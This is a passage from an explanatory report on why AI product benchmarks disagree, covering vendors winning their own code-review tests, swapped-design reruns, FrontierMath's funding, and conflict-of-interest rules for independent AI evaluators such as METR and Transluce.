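This assumes equal gains, as in the earlier example of Tern and its rival. Call A's real lead *d*, A's advantage *a* and B's advantage *b*. The tests give two equations, *d* + *a* = 10 and *d* − *b* = −10, for three unknowns. Both equations hold if the real lead is 0 and each advantage is 10, but also if the real lead is 6, A's advantage is 4 and B's is 16.

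A third-party benchmark can supply the missing number. If the third party favours neither product and A leads by six points on that benchmark, on the same kind of work, the second answer is right. A third benchmark may also reveal a bias that A and B share, such as leaving out Java, which swapping their two benchmarks would not expose.

A competitor, C, can partly fill this role, as the developers of a third method did in the study by Buchka and colleagues. C is still not quite neutral, because it may gain more if its closest rival does poorly.

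Small tests make all these estimates unreliable. Vendors of code review tools have often used about 50 tasks. If the products succeed or fail independently of each other, the ten-point advantage has a standard error of almost seven points with 50 tasks in each benchmark, and about 2.8 points with 300.

### Swapping the tests of rival papers

In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) took two pairs of papers, each pair proposing rival methods for the same job. The methods in one pair sort cancer patients into subtypes, and those in the other find genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples. The researchers reran each paper's own code, then swapped the study designs within each pair, testing each method with the other paper's data sets, competing methods and performance measures.

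| Method | Under its authors' design | Under the rival authors' design |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus (cancer subtypes) | Clearly first | Fourth at best |
| NEMO (cancer subtypes) | First or joint first on two of four measures | First |
| SFMEB (gene activity) | First in 13 of 15 settings | Behind every competitor in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg (gene activity) | Good in most settings, very poor in some | Behind every competitor in 10 of 15 settings |

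Three of the four methods did worse under the rival's design. When Nießl and colleagues changed the parts of the design separately, the data sets mattered most. This was surprising for the cancer methods, because both papers used the same kinds of data from the same public archive, and PINSPlus's paper covered all ten cancer types in NEMO's. PINSPlus had found significant differences in survival for nine of those ten types on data its own authors had prepared, but it was among the worst methods by the survival measures on the versions NEMO's authors had prepared. The likely cause is differences in preparation, such as how missing values were filled in and how many measurements were kept. Two companies that take their tasks from the same source could also get different rankings if they prepare those tasks differently.

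Nießl and colleagues do not assume that any of the authors tilted their designs, though they cannot rule it out. One of the two explanations they give that involve no bias is the authors' expertise in their own methods. Nießl and colleagues kept the settings from the original papers to avoid favouring any method, but those settings may not have suited the new data. PINSPlus's authors, for example, might have rescaled the data first.

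The other explanation is that a method may do badly on work its authors never intended it for. SFMEB's special strength is that it needs no normalisation, a step that puts samples on a common scale and can go wrong. Its authors tested it on data that are difficult to normalise, while the tests for its rival, MBCdeg, included no such data. Conversely, 12 of the 15 settings in SFMEB's tests had only one sample per group, and MBCdeg's authors never said their method suited such data.

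The right response to a failed rerun depends on which of these explanations applies. If the testers lacked expertise, the makers' advice on settings should restore some of the lost performance. If the product was never meant for the work, better settings will not help, and the useful correction is to narrow the claim. The drop would not show that the author had cheated in either case.

NEMO's good result fits the argument for fixing a comparison's design in advance. Its authors added NEMO to a comparison of existing methods they had already run, so they had less chance to tailor the design to the new method. But NEMO is only one of four methods, and the four are not typical. Nießl and colleagues could use only papers with public code that still ran, which excluded most of the papers they considered. Authors who publish working code may also be more careful in other ways.

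### Code review tools that win their own tests

AI code review is the closest thing to a natural experiment with products. A code review tool reads a proposed change to a program, called a pull request, and comments on problems before anyone accepts the change. Jai (2026), in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, surveyed the benchmarks that vendors had published by February 2026. Greptile, Qodo, Augment Code, Propel, Macroscope and Entelligence had each come first on the test it ran.

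The survey comes from DeepSource, which sells a competing tool and had recently published its own benchmark. Jai admits this conflict of interest and that nobody outside DeepSource had verified its results. The conflict matters little for the survey's count, because readers can easily check who came first in each published table, but it matters more for the criticisms of each rival's method.

The six wins do not prove that the tests were biased, just as academics' wins for their own methods do not. Propel used tasks written by Augment, a competitor, and called them an externally authored test. It reported an overall score of 64%, against the 59% that Augment had reported for its own tool. Using a competitor's tasks removes one source of bias, but Propel still set up the products and ran the test. The word "independent" does not help buyers much either, since Tenki (2026) uses it for a benchmark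 in which Tenki's own product came first, with 84 of 122 bugs found.

Greptile's and Augment's tests allow a rough version of the two-by-two comparison because both used pull requests from the same five open-source projects. In July 2025, Greptile's *AI CODE REVIEW* measured how many of 50 known bugs each tool caught. In December, *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on large open-source projects* (Utture, 2025) reported that Augment won on a corrected and expanded version of Greptile's data. The newsletter Turing Post reprinted the detailed figures. The table shows the share of known problems that four tools found in each test.

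| Tool | Greptile's test | Augment's test |
|---|---|---|
| Greptile | 82% | 45% |
| Cursor | 58% | 41% |
| GitHub Copilot | 54% | 34% |
| CodeRabbit | 44% | 43% |

Greptile led the average of the other three tools by 30 points on its own test and by about six on Augment's. Its lead over CodeRabbit alone fell from 38 points to two. Augment wanted to beat all four tools but had little reason to care about their order, so it corresponds to company C here.

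The drop of about 24 points is too large to ignore, but Greptile's advantage may not account for all of it. The tests were five months apart, so the products could have changed. The lists of correct answers also differed, and Greptile's test counted only one known bug in each pull request. It ignored false alarms, so a tool that commented on everything would have lost no points. These differences could have affected some tools more than others.

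### CodeReviewBench: counting what developers act on

In *CODEREVIEWBENCH*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid expert answer lists by counting a tool's suggestion as useful only if the developer then changed the code to address it. To favour one tool, an author would have to influence what thousands of developers do.

Each day, their software searches GitHub's public record for pull requests that any of 25 AI review tools has commented on. It takes up to 500 per tool and analyses only those that the project accepted. A language model, GPT-5 Nano, lists the tool's suggestions and the problems that the developer fixed afterwards, then matches the two lists. Precision is the share of suggestions that match a fix, and recall is the share of fixes that match a suggestion. By November 2026, the model had analysed more than 500,000 pull requests, which provided enough data to report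 on 18 tools.

More than half of the pull requests showed no human activity after the tool's review. This might mean that the comments were poor or that nobody read them, so Zhang and colleagues kept only pull requests with a later human comment or commit. They also removed pull requests opened by bots and limited how many could come from one developer in one project. These filters left about 41% of the data.

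To check the judging model, experts reviewed 125 of its decisions. They felt able to settle 111 and agreed with the model on 95 of those. In a separate sample of 150 comments, experts decided that 60.7% had identified a real problem, and tools that did well by this measure also tended to have high precision.

This design lacks one part of cross-platform validation, because the tools do not review the same code. A project usually has one tool, so a tool that careful teams prefer could look better than it is. The ranking stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.86, when Zhang and colleagues adjusted for nine differences, such as programming language and change size, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured.

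They therefore also ran tools on a fixed test, in which every tool reviewed the same 50 pull requests and experts had listed 136 problems. Eleven tools had results in both parts, and their precision rankings in the two had a correlation of 0.69 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.94). The agreement is probably real, but it could be anywhere from weak to almost complete. This is enough to divide the tools broadly into more and less precise ones, but not to claim that the third is better than the fourth.

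The two rankings by F1, the usual overall score, did not agree at all (correlation −0.05). F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a tool needs both to score well. Recall seems to be the cause of the disagreement, since the two parts define a missed problem differently. A developer may leave a genuine fault for later, so it is never counted. An expert may list that fault but leave out something that matters only to the project. Among developers, precision was on average about one and a half times recall, while on the fixed test it was lower than recall.

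Other fixed tests also differ on what a good review should contain. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned human reviewers' comments into tests that a computer can run, and found that AI tools often comment on different aspects of the code than people do. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which tests whether tools can find known bugs, the best tool found about a third of them and Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%. In CodeReviewBench, the tool listed as Gemini, probably the same product, matched 43.8% of developers' fixes and came third of 11 on F1.

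The expert list in the fixed part of CodeReviewBench is also incomplete. Zhang and colleagues found 41 groups of comments in which at least three tools raised the same unlisted concern. If many of those concerns were valid, the fixed test penalized tools for correct comments.

Product updates provide better evidence that both parts measure something real. The developer data showed eight sudden changes in a tool's quality, five of which matched public release notes. For five of the eight, Zhang and colleagues also had fixed-test results from before and after the change, and all five moved in the same direction as the developer data. Updates can also distort comparisons. Qodo ranked tenth in the developer data but fifth on the fixed test, largely because 66% of its developer data came from an old version.

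Which tool wins still depends on the measure. Greptile came second on precision but sixth of 11 on F1, because it suggested only 37.4% of what developers fixed. CodeRabbit came first when recall was weighted more heavily, but eighth when precision was. Greptile, Qodo and Augment had each won their own benchmark, but none of them came first on any of the five measures in the main table, which uses the standard filters. This is the best available evidence that vendors' wins in this market do not carry over to other benchmarks. However, Augment came first under the strictest filters, which keep only projects with several contributors and a human reviewer.

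Zhang and colleagues also have commercial ties. The company Martian funded the work, employs most of them and maintains the benchmark, though it has no product among the 18 tools. One author works for Greptile and another, Akshay Utture, for Augment. The fixed test builds partly on data that these two companies had released, which Zhang and colleagues audited and revised before use. They also thank staff at four other vendors for advice. They disclose all of this, and the standard results do not favor Greptile or Augment. But the same team ran both parts of the study, so the agreement between the parts is weaker evidence than a rerun by an unrelated team would be. Augment's marketing is less careful about independence. On Augment's website, Galstian (2026), in *CodeRabbit vs Greptile vs Augment Cosmos*, cites Martian's leaderboard as "independent" evidence against Greptile's 82%.

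### Rankings that change without a stake

Two benchmarks can rank the same systems differently even when no company is testing its own platform. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, compared GSO and SWE-fficiency, in which coding agents try to make real programs run faster. Eight entries appear on both leaderboards, all using the same agent software, OpenHands, with different models. The leaderboards rank nine of the 28 possible pairs of entries in opposite order. GPT-5 came seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency.

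The scoring rules explain part of this. GSO counts the tasks on which the agent's program is correct and at least as fast as an expert's. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up on each task by the expert's to get a ratio *r*, then takes a harmonic mean over the *N* tasks:

score = *N* / Σ 1/max(*r*, 0.001)

Suppose an agent equals the expert on 497 of 498 tasks and fails badly on the last. GSO's rule would give it 99.8%. Under SWE-fficiency's rule, each of the 497 tasks adds 1 to the sum and the failure adds 1,000, so the score is 498/1,497, or 0.33. Matching the expert on every task would give 1. In the real results, the ten worst tasks made up 58.5% to 82.8% of an entry's weight.

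When Chen and colleagues rescored the SWE-fficiency results with GSO's rule, the number of reversed pairs fell from nine to six. The remaining six presumably come from the tasks and chance. Scoring both benchmarks with SWE-fficiency's rule raised the number to 11, so a common rule does not guarantee agreement.

About a third of the pairs changed order between the two tests, although no entry was tested on its own developer's benchmark. This gives a rough idea of how much benchmarks disagree even when no developer has that advantage. If a vendor's win on its own benchmark fails to repeat on someone else's, the vendor's stake in the result may therefore explain only part of the change. Eight entries on two tests are too few to estimate a general rate.

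Even the reference solutions did not always pass when rerun. Chen and colleagues ran the experts' faster programs three times on each of four types of cloud computer and applied each benchmark's own rule for a valid task. The tasks that passed every time were 411 of 498 on SWE-fficiency, 39 of 102 on GSO and 11 of 140 on a third benchmark, SWE-Perf. The typical SWE-Perf solution changed the running time by 0.03%, so ordinary variation between runs could hide the improvement. A tester who got a different ranking on SWE-Perf would have to rule out the computer as the cause before blaming the author.

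All eight entries used OpenHands, so they cannot show whether the models would rank in the same order on another platform. Zhang and colleagues have a little evidence from code review. They put three combinations of models into one simple review agent with many fixed steps, and each combination found 48 of the listed problems, though not the same 48. In a simpler tool that sends the code to a model in a single pass, the share found varied by 15.4 points across four model families. A model's lead on one platform may therefore shrink or disappear on another that leaves the model less to decide.

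### How seldom outsiders check

In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 from 64 technical reports on openly available language models. Only eight included any third-party evaluation. Separately, eight used scores from rerunning the competing models under a single set-up, while 22 copied at least some of those models' scores from other reports. A team that cannot run a rival's model may have to copy its scores, but those scores may come from tests run under different conditions.

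Language models coded the reports, and a program checked that their quotations were real, but no person checked the coding. The two main coders agreed well on these items. The count also leaves out any outside test published after a report came out, so the models covered in the reports may have had more outside testing than the count shows.

Readers also can't easily use published scores to build a table of how each product did on each benchmark. Lin and Lin (2026), in *BALANCE OF BENCHMARKS*, collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model versions on 148 benchmarks. These scores covered only 10.3% of the possible combinations, and developers had used conflicting test procedures for 38 of the benchmarks.

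An outsider who wants to supply missing results may not know what to run. The audit *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* began after its two authors found reported scores about ten points apart for what was nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified. They spent an afternoon on the documents and still could not tell which score to cite. Eight of the twelve papers they then audited were about agents, and seven of those specified their harness only in part. The eighth, the original SWE-bench paper, scored zero, partly because it had tested models directly with a prompt and had no agent harness to describe.

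All eight lacked a fingerprint of the exact software environment. Some gave a name instead, but a name such as "latest" can refer to different software a year later. The audit is a pilot scored by one person, and another scorer might change a few of the scores. Its main recommendation is to publish the fingerprint, which would take a benchmark author very little effort.

### Marking scores that only the maker has reported

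Until more people rerun benchmarks, readers at least need to know which scores nobody else has checked. Evaluation Cards, the system that Reuel and colleagues used to count published results, adds this information to each score. It first identifies what the score measures, because two results with the same benchmark name may use different scoring rules or cover different subsets, such as all the mathematics problems or only the algebra.

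The system then labels each result as first-party, third-party or collaborative. It groups results for the same model, benchmark and measure, and records whether more than one party has reported them. If so, it compares the scores, flags any difference above its 5% threshold and lists the settings that differ.

If Tern published its 73% on RepairSet, the card would label the score first-party and show that no other party had reported one. If a university later measured 60%, the card would show both scores, flag the gap and list differences such as the university's shorter time limit. It would not indicate which score was right. Reuel and colleagues deliberately give no grades, and offer a plain-language version for readers such as regulators.

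The label would be most useful for agents. Scores reported only by the maker made up 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Agent results are also the hardest to repeat, and none in the collection included both the evaluation plan and the limits placed on the agent.

The system relies on evaluators to disclose their relationship to the model's maker accurately. The label also shows who measured the score, not who wrote the benchmark. If an outsider ran RepairSet exactly as Tern's engineer designed it, the card would list the result as third-party, even though her choice of tasks would still favour Tern.

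## Who counts as independent when labs supply money, access and jobs

A third-party label also leaves out what the tester receives from the company under test, such as money, early access to models or the prospect of a job. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for, is a well-documented example.

### FrontierMath: who paid, who owned the problems and who knew

More than 60 mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems for Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it approached several possible funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI. OpenAI supplied money and technical expertise and commissioned 300 problems. It owns all of them and has the solutions to all but 50.

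Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. The contract required OpenAI's permission to name it, which Epoch had requested before the announcement but received only ahead of the launch of OpenAI's o3 model on 20 December. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI reported that day that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but explained only later that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions.

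Many of the mathematicians did not know either. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch did not do so systematically. Most believed only Epoch would use their problems, according to a forum post that The Decoder cites. Epoch has since called its communication a mistake. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start, and to disclose both publicly.

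The 25.2% score may still have been correct. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported it accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on a holdout set, which it was still developing. OpenAI owned the test and reported the score, and nobody else had checked it when it made news.

OpenAI had also agreed orally not to train its models on the problems. It could still run each new version of a model on them and keep the changes that raised the score, much as Tern's engineer could with ten versions of her agent. Whether OpenAI did this is unknown. Its competitors could not have done it, because Epoch may not share the questions and answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written consent.

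The holdout set consists of the 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI does not receive. If a model does much worse on these than on the other 250, its maker's access to the solutions has probably helped it. But 50 problems are too few to reliably reveal anything except a large gap. For a model that truly solves a quarter of such problems, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of almost seven points, so the gap would have to reach about 13 points to be significant. If o3 had scored 10% on the holdout set, that would have been a clear warning, but a score of 18% could easily have been chance. OpenAI also receives the statements of these 50 problems, so in principle it could pay mathematicians to solve them.

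Epoch kept some important powers. It managed the writing of the problems, and it is free to test any company's model on them and publish the result. OpenAI controlled who else could see the problems and, for a while, whether the public knew of its role. OpenAI has also commissioned another, harder set of problems, which gives Epoch a reason to stay on good terms with it. Epoch argues that a benchmark of this size needs a lot of money, and that working with industry sponsors makes it more useful to the field.

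### What AEF-1 requires

Since then, organisations that test AI systems have tried to agree on what independence means. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve of them, has published a standard called AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes several of its clauses in order to criticise them (Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). The main requirements on independence are these:

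- **Control (2.2).** The maker of the tested system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **A conflict policy (2.3).** The evaluator must publish a policy on conflicts of interest for its independent evaluations, and follow it.
- **Disclosure (2.4).** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts that bear on the evaluation. These include any stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator. A checklist also asks whether anyone working on the evaluation works at the same time for the tested company or a direct competitor.

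The standard also covers access to the model, payment that depends on the findings, and the recusal of anyone with a conflict of interest.

Under the disclosure rule, Epoch could hardly have accepted a contract that let OpenAI decide when to reveal its role. The rule on control might not have changed anything, because OpenAI owned the problems but did not own or run Epoch, even though control of a benchmark's questions can matter as much as control of the organization that runs it.

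### The letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, with access like that of employees. The Forum answered on 18 September with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed in a personal capacity. It sets five conditions:

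- Evaluators are independent. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them and never make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company takes in several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may ask for redactions only for reasons such as security, privacy and critical intellectual property.
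- The company may not retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering conclusions, and the evaluator's funding has to survive them.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work.

The first condition is broader than AEF-1's rule on control because it covers every leading AI company, not just the one under test. Some signatories run organisations that could win work if companies followed the letter. But the ban on other significant business would reduce some evaluators' income, so the letter does not simply serve their interests. The letter presents embedding as an addition to wider public access, which would let researchers who have no agreement with a company check its claims.

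### Donations from employees

The letter restricts payments from companies but does not mention gifts from their employees, which can make up a large share of an evaluator's revenue. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wrote its *Independence and Transparency Policy* to comply with requirement 2.3 of AEF-1. The policy reports that Transluce received no revenue from AI companies in 2025, but that 6% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as donations without conditions.

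Transluce refuses any funding that would give the funder editorial control, and these donors did not act for their employers. The money could still influence Transluce without any pressure from Anthropic, because its staff can see that the organization would lose almost a third of its income if Anthropic's employees stopped giving.

Transluce's policy bars people from evaluating an AI company's systems if they work for that company or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependant. When Transluce publishes findings about a system, it discloses money from the system's maker, the maker's immediate competitors and the employees of either. It has never carried out a paid evaluation, but the policy allows it to if it discloses the payment.

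Transluce counts donors as employees only if they held the job when they gave the money. The 32% would therefore exclude someone who left Anthropic last year and still owns shares, as well as an outside investor. This makes the combined 38% a minimum for money from people with a stake in these companies. Still, few organisations publish such a number, and it is more useful to readers than a general promise of independence.

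METR, another non-profit that assesses the most advanced AI systems, has a stricter rule. It refuses donations that employees of leading AI companies make or direct, and it has never accepted funding from the companies. Under that rule, Transluce would have had to find 38% of its 2025 revenue elsewhere. But METR does accept access to AI companies' systems and large amounts of free model use.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

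Bak-Coleman (2026) thinks such rules miss most of the problem. In November 2026, his *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* mapped the ties between AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, charities that fund evaluators, and staff who move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether readers would still call the evaluators independent if the AI companies were oil companies.

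Bak-Coleman's map records relationships but does not show that any of them changed a finding. He made it with a lot of help from AI and invites corrections. His argument is mostly about legitimacy, and for that he needs to show only that a sensible outsider would trust the evaluators less. He takes this test from METR's own conflict policy, which asks staff to write down a possible conflict in full and consider whether a reasonable person outside METR would then have materially less trust in the assessment. One weakness is that staff must guess what the outsider would think.

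His second post, from 3 December, goes through AEF-1 looking for conflicts that its checklist would miss. The question about employment covers only people who work for the company during the evaluation. It would not catch someone who left last month, finished a consulting contract or is considering a job offer. He gives three examples:

- A member of METR's staff who had recently left OpenAI contributed to a METR report in May 2026 that assessed OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job.
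- A researcher who had advised OpenAI on AI persuasion, and whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to its report on GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce study that evaluated GPT-4o.
- One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic around the time METR assessed the company. The checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, which was correct as the question is worded.

Bak-Coleman took the third example from the disclosures section of METR's own report. METR therefore disclosed more than the checklist required, and the example counts against the standard more than against METR's openness. It doesn't settle whether the evaluator should have taken part.

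Transluce's rules would not clearly exclude the researcher in the second example either. Staff must report potential conflicts, and Transluce may then remove them from the work or supervise them more closely. But recusal is automatic only for people who currently work for the company or have a significant financial interest in it. The rules also cover only employees, board members and supervised contractors, so they might not apply to an academic co-author.

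Older fields count past jobs as competing interests for a fixed period. The journal *PNAS* treats a competing interest as relevant if it arose in the 48 months before an author submitted the paper, and Bak-Coleman reports that every conflict policy he has read has such a period. It would be easy to add one to AEF-1. But it would not cover a job offer, and the GUIDE-LLM checklist for behavioural scientists doesn't either, so the older rules may help less here than he suggests.

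Journal rules like this one specify what authors must disclose, but a conflicted author can usually still publish. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter with the panels that write medical guidelines. A panel member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. AI evaluators could adopt the same rule. Someone who has just left OpenAI probably knows things about its systems that nobody else on the team does, and could explain them without helping to decide the conclusion.

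Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator but does not bar a rival from doing so. The two heart associations count ties to the maker of a competing drug or device as relevant. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so the example is evidence only of a possible conflict of interest involving a rival.

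Bak-Coleman illustrates the checklist's remaining gaps with a made-up evaluator who helped to found an AI company. The evaluator gave his shares to his sister, who still works there. His father invested in the company and also funds the evaluation through a charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job, and he worries that he would lose the job and any further invitations if he wrote a harsh report. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the checklist covers the sister's shares, the father's investment or the hope of being invited back. An evaluator might still disclose them under the general duty to disclose potential conflicts, but only if he recognised them as conflicts without being asked.

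People involved in the Forum responded to his first post by sending him the text of AEF-1. They have had little time to answer the second. Bak-Coleman expects some to reply that the billionaires have moved their holdings into charities and that former employees have sold their shares. Both facts would weaken particular examples, but he thinks the evaluators' money and staff would still come from the same circle as the companies'.

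To test how much the structure matters, evaluators with ties to labs and evaluators without them could assess the same system under the same conditions, as in the previous section's reruns, and publish their conclusions separately. The letter's second condition would produce some of this evidence if the several evaluators inside a company do not all have the same funders.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

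An evaluator can refuse a lab's money and jobs, but it cannot examine an unreleased model unless the lab grants access. METR's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 show what an evaluator can do under different terms of access.

On 1 September, METR (2026) published a short assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR received no payment. It drafted the text and approved the final version, but Anthropic could review and edit it in between. The assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR had ten working days of access and ran only a few tests of its own. In the previous section's terms, the assessment was partly an outsider's reading of first-party scores.

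The terms improved in October, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have access like that of employees. In a French news report, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) wrote that the team had six members and noted that Anthropic could not veto the team's conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore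 know what kind of evidence is missing, but they cannot check METR's reasoning without seeing it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had already warned against relying on judgement that outsiders cannot inspect. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of these risks is too young for an auditor simply to verify a company's claims, and that the evidence itself should be public. Her argument also applies to benchmarks. The more evidence a tester can publish, the less readers need to know about the tester's friends and funders. When most of the evidence is secret, readers have to rely almost entirely on the tester's independence.

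Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff to be an effective check and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He adds that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

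METR's published conclusions are evidence that an evaluator can criticize a lab it depends on for access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would have been unlikely to publish either finding. The findings do not rule out a milder influence, since outsiders cannot know what METR might have written if it had no access to lose.

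### How companies can favour lenient evaluators without corrupting anyone

A company can also get more favorable evaluations by choosing its evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on outside assessors the companies chose.

Suppose ten evaluators examine Tern's products. Five are strict and report a serious problem 60% of the time, and five are lenient and report one 20% of the time. After each round, Tern invites back only those that reported no problem. On average, two strict and four lenient evaluators remain after one round, and 0.8 strict and 3.2 lenient after two. The strict evaluators' share has then fallen from a half to a fifth, and the expected rate of reported problems from 40% to 28%. This happens even if no evaluator changes its standards,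 takes a bribe or lies on a conflict-of-interest form.

Anthropic departed from this pattern when it gave METR much deeper access a few months after the critical review in May. One case is not enough to establish how companies usually choose evaluators, and a well-known evaluator may be hard to drop. A complete public list of the evaluators each company has invited, refused and dropped would help to settle the question.

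*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the wider system in which evaluators work. It describes the effect of evaluators' independence on the market as hard to study with either mathematics or real data. The simulation has six AI companies, an evaluator, the media, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Language models can play the companies, funders and regulator, while fixed rules govern the customers and the scoring. A run lasts 40 rounds, each representing about a month.

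Every company has a level of ability in six areas, including coding, safety and communication. A benchmark weights each area, and a company's score is the weighted sum of its abilities plus random error. The companies cannot see the exact weights, but they learn about them from their scores and adjust their spending accordingly. Customers' satisfaction depends on the same abilities, weighted by what each group of customers needs. The researchers measure the gap between a company's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match the benchmark.

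A simplified two-area case shows how the gap between benchmark score and customer satisfaction can grow. A company has 80 points in coding and 50 in communication. The benchmark weights them 80:20, and customers weight them equally, so the score is 74 and satisfaction is 65. Ten more points in either area would raise satisfaction to 70, but the score would rise to 82 if the points were in coding and only to 76 if they were in communication. A company that follows the benchmark will therefore invest in coding, and the gap will widen from 9 points to 12.

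In this example the evaluator has no stake in any company, yet the benchmark still overstates what customers get. Removing conflicts of interest would not help unless somebody also corrected the weights. Random error adds to the overstatement because each company's published score in the simulation is its best so far. Over 40 rounds, the published score of a company whose abilities never changed would rise by about 2.2 standard deviations of that error.

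In the experiment they report in most detail, Dave and colleagues compare public benchmarks with ones that keep their items and weights private. Privacy narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the private weights rewarded. The researchers treat such results as hypotheses and acknowledge that their assumptions partly determine the gap. For example, they set customers' needs by hand and built in a mismatch between what benchmarks reward and what customers want. The simulation is better evidence that an honest evaluator can mislead customers than of how often this happens.

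### Whether anyone could meet the strictest rule

To meet all the objections above, an evaluator would have to take no money, free computing or donations from AI companies or their employees, use nobody who had recently worked for an AI company, and know what its donors own. The table compares METR and Transluce with this demanding standard.

| Condition | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| No money from AI companies | Meets it | Met it in 2025, but its policy allows such money with disclosure |
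| No donations from their employees | Meets it | Does not meet it (38% of 2025 revenue) |
| No free computing from them | Does not meet it | Policy allows it with disclosure |
| No recent employees of the tested company | Did not meet it in one 2026 report, according to Bak-Coleman | Policy sets no waiting period |
| Donors' holdings in AI companies are public | Names donors but not their holdings | Policy covers companies and their employees, not outside investors |

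An evaluator with enough money could probably meet every condition in the table, although a long waiting period would exclude some of the people who understand these systems best. It is harder to ensure that the company cannot withdraw access. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. But anyone who studies its unreleased models depends on it operationally, because Anthropic decides who may see them.

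Only a third party can remove evaluators' dependence on the companies they assess. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies would no longer choose and pay their own. A regulator could go further and require companies to give access to the evaluators it appoints. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be. A legal duty can also fail if the law defines it badly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) points to a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

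The problem is smaller for most benchmarks because they compare products anyone can buy. A university that wants to rank Tern's agent against its rival's needs only two ordinary subscriptions and some computing power, and neither company has to know about the test. A tester of released products could therefore do the work under the strictest rule, as long as someone without a stake pays the salaries. It would have to give up early access, so its results would appear some time after launch, when the makers' own scores had already been in the news.

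## Whether test questions should be public or secret

A university that ranks Tern's agent against its rival's through ordinary subscriptions has to send every task to both companies. Either company could keep the tasks and train its next version on them, and the university would probably never find out. If the university also publishes the tasks, other companies may train on them too, perhaps by accident, because developers collect much of their training data from the web.

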